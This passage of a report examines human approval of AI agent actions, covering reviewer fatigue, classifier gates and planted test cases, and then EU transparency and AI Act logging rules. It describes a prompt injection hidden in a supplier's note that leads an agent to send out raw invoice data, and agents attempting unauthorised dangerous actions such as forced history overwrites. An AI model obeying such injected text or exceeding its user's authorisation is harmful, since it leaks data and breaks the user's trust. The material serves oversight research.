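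Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them there were or whether it assigned the planted command's position at random.

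The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells the classifier, designed the test and had a product decision to justify. The testers had none of their own code at stake and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, the result is much stronger evidence of weak review than the 97%, and the gap between the two rates is too large for these problems to explain easily.

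Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

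### Do reviewers stop looking or learn to trust?

A falling rate of objections can be reasonable if the work under review has improved. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of habituation or improvement in public software projects where coding agents submit pull requests (proposed code changes) and people approve them, comment on them or ask for corrections. The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

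The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of the reviewers' histories to 36.8% in the late half, while requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The proposed changes did not get smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more lenient towards Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, so improvement in a single product is less likely to explain the trend.

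But all four agents in the main comparison were updated during the period, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas the biggest rises in approval came with the biggest falls in comments. This argument is weaker than it seems, because better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers would find fewer problems even if they looked just as hard. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes waiting in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent on the code.

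The researchers favour habituation as the explanation for the rise in approvals, but admit they cannot rule out justified trust. Planting bugs for reviewers to find could distinguish the two. If reviewers caught as many of the planted bugs in their hundredth review as in their tenth, the rise would look like justified trust.

### Screens that state the consequence

Some bad approvals happen because the approval screen doesn't show the facts a careful person would need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the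 file name is ordinary.

The researchers had 80 volunteers judge such requests on one of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
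| User's instruction and full log of events added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The statement links to the events that support it, but the reviewer decides whether the action is forbidden.

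Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and it is uncertain whether organising them helped further. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests on each screen, so one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

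Even with the barest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that reviewing was the volunteers' only job and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation may become the main risk when violations are rare.

The statement of the consequence was always correct in the study, but in a separate test without people, the software meant to produce it identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. A reviewer who relies on a confident statement might approve the seven missed violations more readily than with no statement. The researchers recommend testing this with deliberately wrong statements.

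### Asking people less often

If attention runs out, a gate should spend it on the requests that need it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. A guard scores 125 actions for risk, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges correctly after ℓ earlier reviews is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

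Here C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C reviews the reviewer is always right, and after that reliability drops by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending everything let 57% through. (Both figures are high because Turan chose hard cases.)

Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. Anthropic's test supports a decline over a session but suggests a much lower starting point. If people catch only 17% of dangerous commands early on, preventing fatigue would still leave most of those commands uncaught. Rationing questions would have to make people more attentive than they are at the start of an ordinary session, perhaps because a rare question stands out.

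Someone also has to decide which actions need human approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, language models playing three reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Having users write the rules in advance may not help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer.

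From 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. If a gate learns its rules from past clicks and stops prompting after 20 approvals, it could turn 20 careless clicks into a standing permission.

Fewer questions make each recorded approval more credible to an auditor. But no person has approved the remaining actions individually, and responsibility for them moves to whoever set the threshold. The gate's records should name that person and the rule, and somebody should check a sample of the actions that went through without a question. Otherwise, a dangerous action that the guard scored as safe will come to light only if it causes visible damage.

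### Planting bad cases in daily work

A company can test its reviewers by planting cases with known errors in their normal work. With 100 such cases spread across a team, it can estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The results give an auditor evidence of whether the review works, which a year of approvals cannot provide.

An insurer could plant a test claim that doesn't match the list but that the patient's file justifies paying, such as a vitamin D test for someone with bone pain. If the medical director signs the batch of denials with that claim in it, the review has failed. If the signing screen doesn't let the director open the file, the fault lies with whoever designed the process, because no director could have passed the test. ProPublica's timing figures suggest a problem but don't distinguish as clearly between a director who didn't check the file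 and one who couldn't.

A planted case must not take effect if the reviewer approves it. Once the test is over, the audit trail must mark the case as a test so that it doesn't distort the counts of real decisions. Reviewers who know about the tests may pay more attention, which is useful, but they may also learn to recognise the planted cases. If managers use catch rates to rank staff, reviewers have a reason to refuse too much, so the company also needs to count the harmless cases they wrongly refuse.

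### Keeping a copy of the screen

An approval record usually contains a name, a time and an answer. It should also preserve what the reviewer saw (including any warning that required scrolling), which documents they opened, whether they decided on one case or a batch, and how long the screen was open before they clicked. Like the grants in Zhao's email case, it should tie the approval to the exact action.

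Hossain and colleagues found that people approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on the display. Without a copy of the screen, an auditor who finds a bad approval cannot tell whether the reviewer ignored the relevant fact or never saw it. Keeping a copy protects reviewers from blame for a poor design and makes it harder for a company to use their approvals to avoid responsibility.

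The drawbacks are more surveillance of staff and more copies of sensitive data, such as patients' files. Storing a reference and a hash avoids some of the copying. Timing data also become less useful once people know that someone checks them, because a doctor who learns that a 1.2-second review looks bad can wait a minute before clicking.

### Putting a classifier in the reviewer's place

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by removing the person from most decisions. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder usually run without a check. For other actions, a classifier decides whether to block the action based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot use them to get an action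 approved. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

A classifier doesn't tire, and in the seeded test its block rate stayed flat however long the session was. A company can also rerun each new version on thousands of planted cases, which no human team would tolerate. In earlier tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

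In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. If the classifier allows the overwrite anyway, the log contains only a model's inference that the user approved it.

A useful record would therefore include the user's words that the classifier relied on, the versions of the classifier and its rules, and the name of whoever switched auto mode on. That person gave a general permission and may never have seen the action. Under manual approval, the record at least names someone who had the chance to refuse, although Anthropic's test suggests that this chance is often a weak safeguard. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.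 This advice fits the test results if people read a rare, important request more carefully than their fiftieth routine one, but the test did not measure that.

An insurer in California could not make the same substitution, because the state allows only licensed professionals to make medical denials, however accurate the software is. It could let software pay the claims that match its list and send each mismatch to a doctor with the patient's file. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the traditional way can cost a few hundred dollars. For a 350-dollar blood test, the insurer might be better off paying the claim, as Cigna did with many low-cost claims before it built PxDx.

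## The EU's public database of moderation decisions

Cigna kept the reasons for its denials in its own files, so the patients who sued had little to compare them with. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, requires online platforms to publish theirs. A platform that removes or hides a post, suspends an account or stops paying a user must give that user an explanation, which Article 17 calls a statement of reasons. Article 24(5) requires the platform to send the statement, without personal data and "without undue delay", to a public database that the European Commission runs.

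The database opened on 25 September 2023. At first only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU had to contribute, but in February 2024 the duty extended to smaller ones. Platforms often moderate a post after it has appeared, so many of these decisions don't come from a runtime gate in the strict sense. The database still offers a rare chance to see what outsiders can learn from a very large set of decision records.

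Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, counted 1.49 billion statements in the first 100 days, more than two thirds of them from Google Shopping. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, put the total at 2.8 billion 18 days later, which is hard to reconcile with the 12 to 15 million new statements a day in the two studies. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that counts the records by month, the daily files now take up about four terabytes, and Google Shopping's product removals can reach hundreds of millions a month. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), each statement stays searchable for six months. After that, people have to download the daily files to find it.

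### The fields of one statement

Suppose a platform removes a user's video of a street protest. The table follows the format in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, with invented entries for this video. The last column gives the least informative entry the format accepts.

| Field | Status | Entry for the video | Least informative valid entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | At least one of four types required | Content removed | "Other", with a short text |
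| Facts and circumstances | Required, free text | "The video breached our guidelines" | The same sentence for every video |
| Ground | Required, two choices | Breach of the platform's terms | The same choice every time |
| Clause and explanation | Required for that ground, free text | "Section 4, safety" | The same clause every time |
| Category | Required, 16 choices | Other violation of terms | Other violation of terms |
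| Keyword | Optional | Blank | Blank |
| Type of content | Required | Video | "Other", with a label |
| Language | Optional | Blank | Blank |
| Dates of posting and decision | Required | 3 May and 4 May | Any plausible dates |
| What prompted the decision | Required, four choices | The platform's own initiative | "Other type of notification" |
| Automated detection | Required, yes or no | Yes | The same answer every time |
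| Automated decision | Required, three choices | Partially automated | Partially automated |
| Countries affected | Required | All 27 EU members | The same list every time |
| Platform's identifier | Required | A code | A code that only the platform can trace |

The Commission's software rejects a statement if a required field is empty or holds a value not on the list. The entry for the protest video would pass. A reader would learn that a platform had removed a video under its own terms, but not what the video showed or which rule it broke.

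Kaushal and colleagues compared an earlier version of the format with the law. Of its 33 fields, eight were always mandatory, 11 were mandatory under certain conditions and eight were optional. The documentation left the status of the other six unclear. They concluded that platforms had a lot of discretion over what to disclose, although Article 17 requires statements to be precise and specific. Article 17 also requires platforms to tell users how they can contest a decision, but neither that version nor the current one has a field for this.

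The same study examined how useful the statements are as legal evidence. A platform that sends none may be in breach of the DSA and face penalties. A small number is harder to interpret, because the platform may have restricted little content or reported little of what it restricted. In a sample of 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms had based 99.8% of their decisions on their own terms and 0.2% on the law. A platform that calls a post illegal has to name the legal ground, which a lawyer can check against the statute, whereas a platform that relies on its terms is interpreting rules it wrote itself.

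### Checking the database against the platforms' own reports

The DSA also makes platforms publish transparency reports, which give totals for a period instead of individual decisions. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci used these reports to check the database. They took all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms had sent in the first 100 days, then searched each platform's latest report for figures on the same subjects. Most of the disagreements between the database and the reports concerned automation.

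| Platform | Transparency report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 94% of removals automatic | No decision fully automated, 99% partially |
| Instagram | 98% of removals automatic | No decision fully automated, 93% partially |
| LinkedIn | 99% of removed content detected automatically | 85% |
| TikTok | 45% of removals automatic, advertisements excluded | 95% |
| X | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts automatic | None |

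Some of these gaps may come from definitions. The Commission defined "fully automated" as a decision process without human intervention, but did not say where the process begins. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has people check the accuracy of its systems, so it may have regarded every decision as partly human. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reading because nobody at Meta looks at the particular post. The periods covered also differed, since TikTok's report covered only September 2023 and the database opened near the end of that month.

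Neither explanation fully accounts for X's entries. X's own report covered 54 days and listed about two million actions, roughly 1.5 million of them automated. It also described models that sometimes act on content without human review. In the database, however, X marked all 466,400 of its statements as involving no automation in either detection or decision. It also dated every decision to the day the content appeared, which would be remarkably fast for people working without automation. X classed 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, while its report listed violent speech and abuse as the most common problems.

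The difference in volume is weaker evidence against X, because X may not have owed a statement for many of its account actions. Article 17 exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which is roughly what most people call spam, and 95% of the account actions in X's report were for spam and platform manipulation.

At least one contradiction looks like an honest mistake. Snapchat attributed several hundred decisions to "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators appoint to report illegal content, before any regulator had appointed one. Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name. The format accepted the entries because "trusted flagger" was one of the permitted values.

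### The 2024 European elections

If a platform does more to counter election disinformation before a vote, one might expect its moderation records to show it. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms, covering March to October 2024. The study divided them into three periods: before the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June, between those elections and the Parliament's vote on the Commission President on 18 July, and after that vote.

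For each platform and period, they measured how fast the daily number of statements rose or fell, and how steady that trend was:

strength = 1 − Var(residuals) / Var(trend + residuals)

Residuals are the daily ups and downs left after removing the trend and any regular cycle, such as a weekly one. A value near 1 means that the trend outweighs this noise. On six of the eight platforms the trend turned upwards after the June elections, but only modestly. The researchers also considered whether platforms had put off their election work, which would have produced a wave of decisions in September about posts from June and July. They found no such wave.

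They then looked for sudden changes. Their software flagged 29 June on five platforms and 19 July on three, and they suggest new EU sanctions on Belarus and a worldwide computer outage, respectively, as possible causes. These matches are weak evidence, since almost any date has some major news. More usefully, they examined the statements behind eight of the largest spikes. Only one was clearly connected to the elections. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted on comments it had labelled as election misinformation, most of them from mid-July. For several of the others, including TikTok's mass suspension of accounts on 10 May, the explanations were too general to reveal any link.

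Tessa and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The platforms may not have changed their moderation, perhaps because they thought their existing practices were sufficient. However, the platforms' own risk assessments had described extra monitoring, dedicated teams and new automated tools for the elections. Alternatively, the platforms may have adapted but the database does not show it, either because they left out details or because its categories are too broad. Some measures, such as limiting political content in advance, may also produce no statements.

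The totals cannot show which of these readings is correct. TikTok sent about 2.6 million statements a day, so removing another 10,000 pieces of election disinformation a day would have raised its count by only 0.4%. The LinkedIn case suggests that a specific label can make even a small campaign visible. Most platforms seldom used such labels, so the absence of a visible response is weak evidence of what they did.

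The study also found that faults from the first 100 days persisted in late 2024. Platforms filled in the required fields but mostly ignored the optional ones, which TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never used. On average, platforms put 41% of their decisions in the vague category "scope of platform service", compared with 43% at the start. X still reported 99% manual moderation, mostly of synthetic media and always on the day of posting.

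On 10 May alone, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements with impossible dates, showing content as moderated before it was posted. These made up about 0.1% of its statements that day, but a simple check would have caught them. The format requires only that the posting date be no earlier than 2000 and the decision date no earlier than 2020. It has no stated rule on which must come first.

### New formats from July 2025

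On 1 July 2025 the Commission introduced common templates for transparency reports and changed the database to match. It renamed the category "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which makes clearer that the category is a catch-all but is no more specific. It added categories for cyber violence and consumer information. It also dropped the pornography category, which had been the most common one for Pinterest and X in the database's first 100 days. "Adult sexual material" remains as a keyword, but keywords are optional, so nobody can reliably compare removals of such material before and after the change.

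The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025 and came out in 2026. Because they are machine-readable, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) could compare them systematically with the 630 million statements that the eight platforms had sent for the same six months. The table shows, in millions, the decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms, and its two columns should in principle agree.

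| Platform | Database | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

The reports contain about 794 million decisions in total, and the database contains 625 million. The exemption for spam might account for part of the gap, but the published figures don't show how much. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million decisions in the database to users' notices of illegal content, compared with 2,961 in its report, so it may have classified the same user complaints differently in each.

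YouTube's report and its statements give totals for advertisements that are within 2% of each other, but the report gives a far higher share of automated decisions.

These figures also make X's claim about automation somewhat more plausible. X sends statements only about illegal content, and according to its report it never acts against such content on its own initiative. People may therefore have handled some of the decisions in the database after users complained. If so, the larger fault is that the other 20.87 million decisions are missing. It is still implausible that staff handled practically every complaint on the day the content appeared.

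Many statements also arrived late. The median delay between a decision and its statement was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, although the Commission promises on the database's front page a view of moderation in "almost real-time". X sent almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period.

Trujillo and colleagues scored X's database entries 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, the lowest possible score, and its transparency report 4.67, the joint highest. They suspect that separate teams produce the entries and the report. The scores involve judgement, but the gap between them suggests that the poor entries are not due to a lack of information inside the company.

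### What the database has achieved

Before 2023, outsiders had to rely mainly on totals covering six months or more. With access to individual decisions, *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) could analyse 439 million statements to study automation and the countries where restrictions applied. Other researchers have built software that matches TikTok's statements to clauses in its terms. The comparisons also revealed specific contradictions, not visible in any single report, that the public could ask platforms about.

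Penalties that depended on the database are harder to find. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, and Tessa and colleagues count X's poor transparency among the reasons. Two years later the Commission fined X 120 million euros over its blue check marks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. None of the breaches concerned X's statements of reasons. X is challenging the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

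The latest decisions concern Meta and address problems that a statement of reasons has no field for. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding a set of promises about Facebook and Instagram. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Users who appeal a removal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Meta has four months to make the changes.

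Three days later, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements that had appeared billions of times on screens in the EU. Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Platforms send statements only about content they have restricted, so an advertisement that stays up does not appear in the database.

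### Repairing the records

A platform can send more statements with little effort, because its software can fill in the fields and submit 100 at a time. Making them informative takes more work and may expose the platform to criticism. The Commission's automatic checks reward only volume, so a platform can meet the formal requirements with entries that contain almost no information. Bromley and Powell described this gap between means and ends, which here occurs in a database of billions of statements.

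The proposed repairs address different defects.

| Defect | Change that would address it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Vague reasons | Required keywords, and fewer catch-all values | False but specific entries |
| Impossible dates | Automatic rejection | Wrong dates in a plausible order |
| Conflicting uses of "automated" | A definition tied to the particular post | Platforms that misapply it |
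| False entries | Comparison of a random sample with the content | Decisions without a statement |
| Missing statements | Comparison with users' notices or internal logs | Content that the platform never acted on |

In their first study, Trujillo and colleagues recommended making keywords mandatory. This would help only if the Commission also limited the use of "other" as a keyword, since YouTube at the time supplied a keyword for about 83% of its statements and always chose "other". They also proposed counting a detection or decision as fully automated if no person had dealt with the particular post or account. Meta could then no longer call a decision partly human just because its staff had tested the software.

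Someone has to see the content to find false entries. A regulator could draw 400 of a platform's statements at random, use the identifiers to demand the posts and internal logs, and check each field against them. That would be enough to estimate the share of wrong entries to within about five percentage points. The regulator would have to sample each platform separately, because most of a pooled sample would be statements about product listings on Google Shopping.

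Such a sample cannot reveal a decision that never reached the database. People whose content a platform restricts can help, because Article 17 entitles them to their own copy of the reasons. If each notice included its database identifier, users could look up their own case, much as Shaw's test client checked its list of answers against the chain. A few thousand volunteers could then estimate how many statements a platform leaves out, though volunteers may not be typical users.

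Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers who pass a vetting process can also request data from the largest platforms, including data that is not public. They must show that they can keep the data secure, study a systemic risk (such as harm to elections) or the measures against it, and publish their results free of charge. With posts and internal logs from June 2024, a researcher could test directly whether the platforms had adapted to the elections. Tessa and colleagues see the Commission's new portal for such requests as a fundamental step forward.

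The platform would still select and deliver the data, so a researcher would need some way to confirm that nothing was missing. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci cite investigations that found widespread obstacles to access in the early years, and the Commission's case against X was partly about X's failure to give approved researchers access to data.

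## The EU AI Act's logging duties and the standards that fill them in

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems much like other products, leaves records with the companies and lets authorities ask for them, whereas the Digital Services Act makes platforms publish theirs. The AI Act's logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, lending and policing, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

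A provider develops such a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A deployer uses it. If a software firm sells an employer a filter that rejects job applications, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The filter works as a runtime gate because the applications it rejects never reach a recruiter.

### What Article 12 asks for

Article 12, in the text on the European Commission's website, takes up less than a page. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

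- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose)
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

For most systems, the article requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose but doesn't specify which events or fields to log. One hiring filter might log every value it reads from a CV while another logs only its errors and results, and both providers could argue that their logging was appropriate.

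Remote biometric identification is the exception. Police use such systems, for example, to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must be able to record at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Under Article 14, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The log must identify them, but it need not show what they saw, how long they looked or whether they disagreed. It also need not keep the input data for searches that produced no match. This protects the privacy of everyone else in the crowd, but it means an auditor can examine wrong matches but not cases where the system failed to recognise a wanted person.

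### Who keeps the logs and who reads them

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period, and banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Each duty covers only the logs that the provider or deployer controls. If the hiring filter runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold no logs and depend on its contract to see them.

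Providers must keep the technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on sale. A regulator who investigates in the third year may therefore find a full description of the filter but no record of the decision in question.

No article requires anyone to read the logs at set times. Deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the instructions require an employer to compare rejection rates every month and it never does, it is in breach. If they only recommend watching for unusual behaviour, a breach would be hard to prove. The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance after selling it, but that duty doesn't require it to read particular log entries.

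Employers may even have a reason not to examine the applications their hiring filters reject, because they must report a serious incident immediately if they identify one. The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, according to the amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Unlawful discrimination by a hiring filter would probably qualify.

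The Act sets stricter requirements for human oversight than for records of it. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, overrule their output and stop them. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. The guide recommends instead that they name the reviewer, state what the reviewer can decide and the conditions for stepping in, and record what happens when the system goes wrong.

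*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and weak oversight. This explanation fits what happened at Cigna, but the paper's reading of the law is less secure. The legislators explicitly required a record of human reviewers only for biometric identification, which suggests they chose not to require one elsewhere. A court could still decide that a deployer cannot monitor a hiring filter without such a record.

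### New dates and an exemption for older systems

None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, published nine days before that date, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the hiring filter, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were set up late.

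Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring filter before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. So an employer could buy a filter in 2029 that has no logging function. Few software products stay the same for years, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

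### Two draft standards

EU product laws usually state a requirement in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU lists it under the Act in the Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

Two draft standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970, the subject of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), comes from the international standards bodies and describes what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should contain, and how to store and share it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing the other, prEN 18229-1, listed by CEN as *AI trustworthiness framework*. It links the technical work to Article 12, incorporates ISO/IEC 24970 by reference and adds rules for biometric systems. *Two standards,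 one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that this division avoids writing the same standard twice. The presumption depends on an annex in prEN 18229-1 that matches clauses to the Act.

National bodies voted on a draft of the international standard from November 2025 to February 2026, and by June it had reached the final draft stage. The European standard went out for comment in May 2026. CEN has scheduled both for publication in Europe in May and June 2027, about six months before the first deadline. Either text may still change.

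The European draft explains traceability under Article 12 to mean that an authority or the provider should be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This would expose an employer that had altered the filter or used it for another purpose. However, if the version placed on the market already contained a faulty rule, the logs could still show that the system conformed fully to that version.

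The draft also defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness. Shaw's test showed that a valid hash chain is not enough to establish integrity in this sense.

### How a risk assessment selects the events

Neither draft contains a fixed list of log entries for every system. Under the international draft, the provider considers risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones to log. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria. It must also state what the system does when a log fails, for example because its memory is full.

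The European draft starts from hazardous situations, those that expose people to harm, including interference with their fundamental rights. The provider answers set questions about each situation, and the answers determine which extra requirements apply. If the harm is irreversible, for instance, the provider must ensure that logs are kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months.

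For the hiring filter, the exercise might produce a list like this invented one.

| Risk the provider foresees | Event to detect | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misreads a CV | It finds no dates in the work history | Application number, error code, next step |
| The filter becomes outdated | The monthly pass rate moves by more than 10 points | Old and new rate, version |
| The employer sets too high a threshold | Someone changes the setting | Old and new value, name of the person |
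| Nobody checks the rejections | No recruiter opens a rejected application for a week | Number of unopened rejections |

The last row is possible because the European draft counts the absence of an expected change as an event. A week in which nothing happens can therefore produce a log entry, which is useful for a control that usually fails through inaction.

The method depends on foresight, because a provider that doesn't expect the filter to mishandle parental leave will not list an event for it. The introduction to the international draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the European draft has a clause on continually reassessing the list. Reassessment helps with future decisions, but it cannot restore details that the filter never logged.

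### One rejected applicant

Suppose the filter requires 36 months of work experience in the past five years. An applicant was employed for 44 months in that period, including 12 on parental leave. The filter treats the leave as a gap, counts 32 months and rejects her. Since women take most parental leave, the rule may amount to indirect sex discrimination.

A provider could plausibly defend the log in the middle column as compliant. No authority or court has had to decide whether it complies, because the duty doesn't apply yet. The right-hand column lists what a regulator would need to find the fault.

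| Question | Minimal log | Needed to find the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| When, and which application? | 14:02 on 9 March, application 5107 | The same |
| Which system? | Filter 4.2 | Also the rules or model weights, and the employer's own settings |
| On what data? | No entry | The CV as submitted, and the values the filter took from it |
| Why? | "Below threshold" | 32 months counted, 36 required, 12 months of leave left out |
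| Did a person look? | No entry | The recruiter's name, what the screen showed, any change to the result |
| What happened to the others? | Their results | The same details for everyone, including those who passed |

An authority could use the minimal log to confirm that version 4.2 rejected the applicant. It would have no reason to suspect that parental leave played a role, and it could not rerun the decision.

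With the fuller records, the regulator can compare groups. Suppose 2,000 people applied, and 200 of them had taken parental leave in the past five years. The filter passed 30 of those 200, or 15%, and 720 of the other 1,800, or 40%. That gap alone doesn't show that the rule is faulty, because people returning from leave may have less experience for other reasons. So the regulator reruns the 170 rejected applications, counting leave as employment and changing nothing else. If 46 now pass, the group's pass rate rises to 76 in 200, or 38%, and the treatment of leave would account for nearly the whole gap.

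If the filter is a trained model, it may have learned the rule about leave from past hiring decisions, without anyone having written it. To find the rule's origin, the regulator would need records from before the filter went on sale. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12 from the appliedAI Institute, recommends giving each dataset and each training run a unique identifier so that engineers can trace a model back to its training data.

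### How authorities get the records

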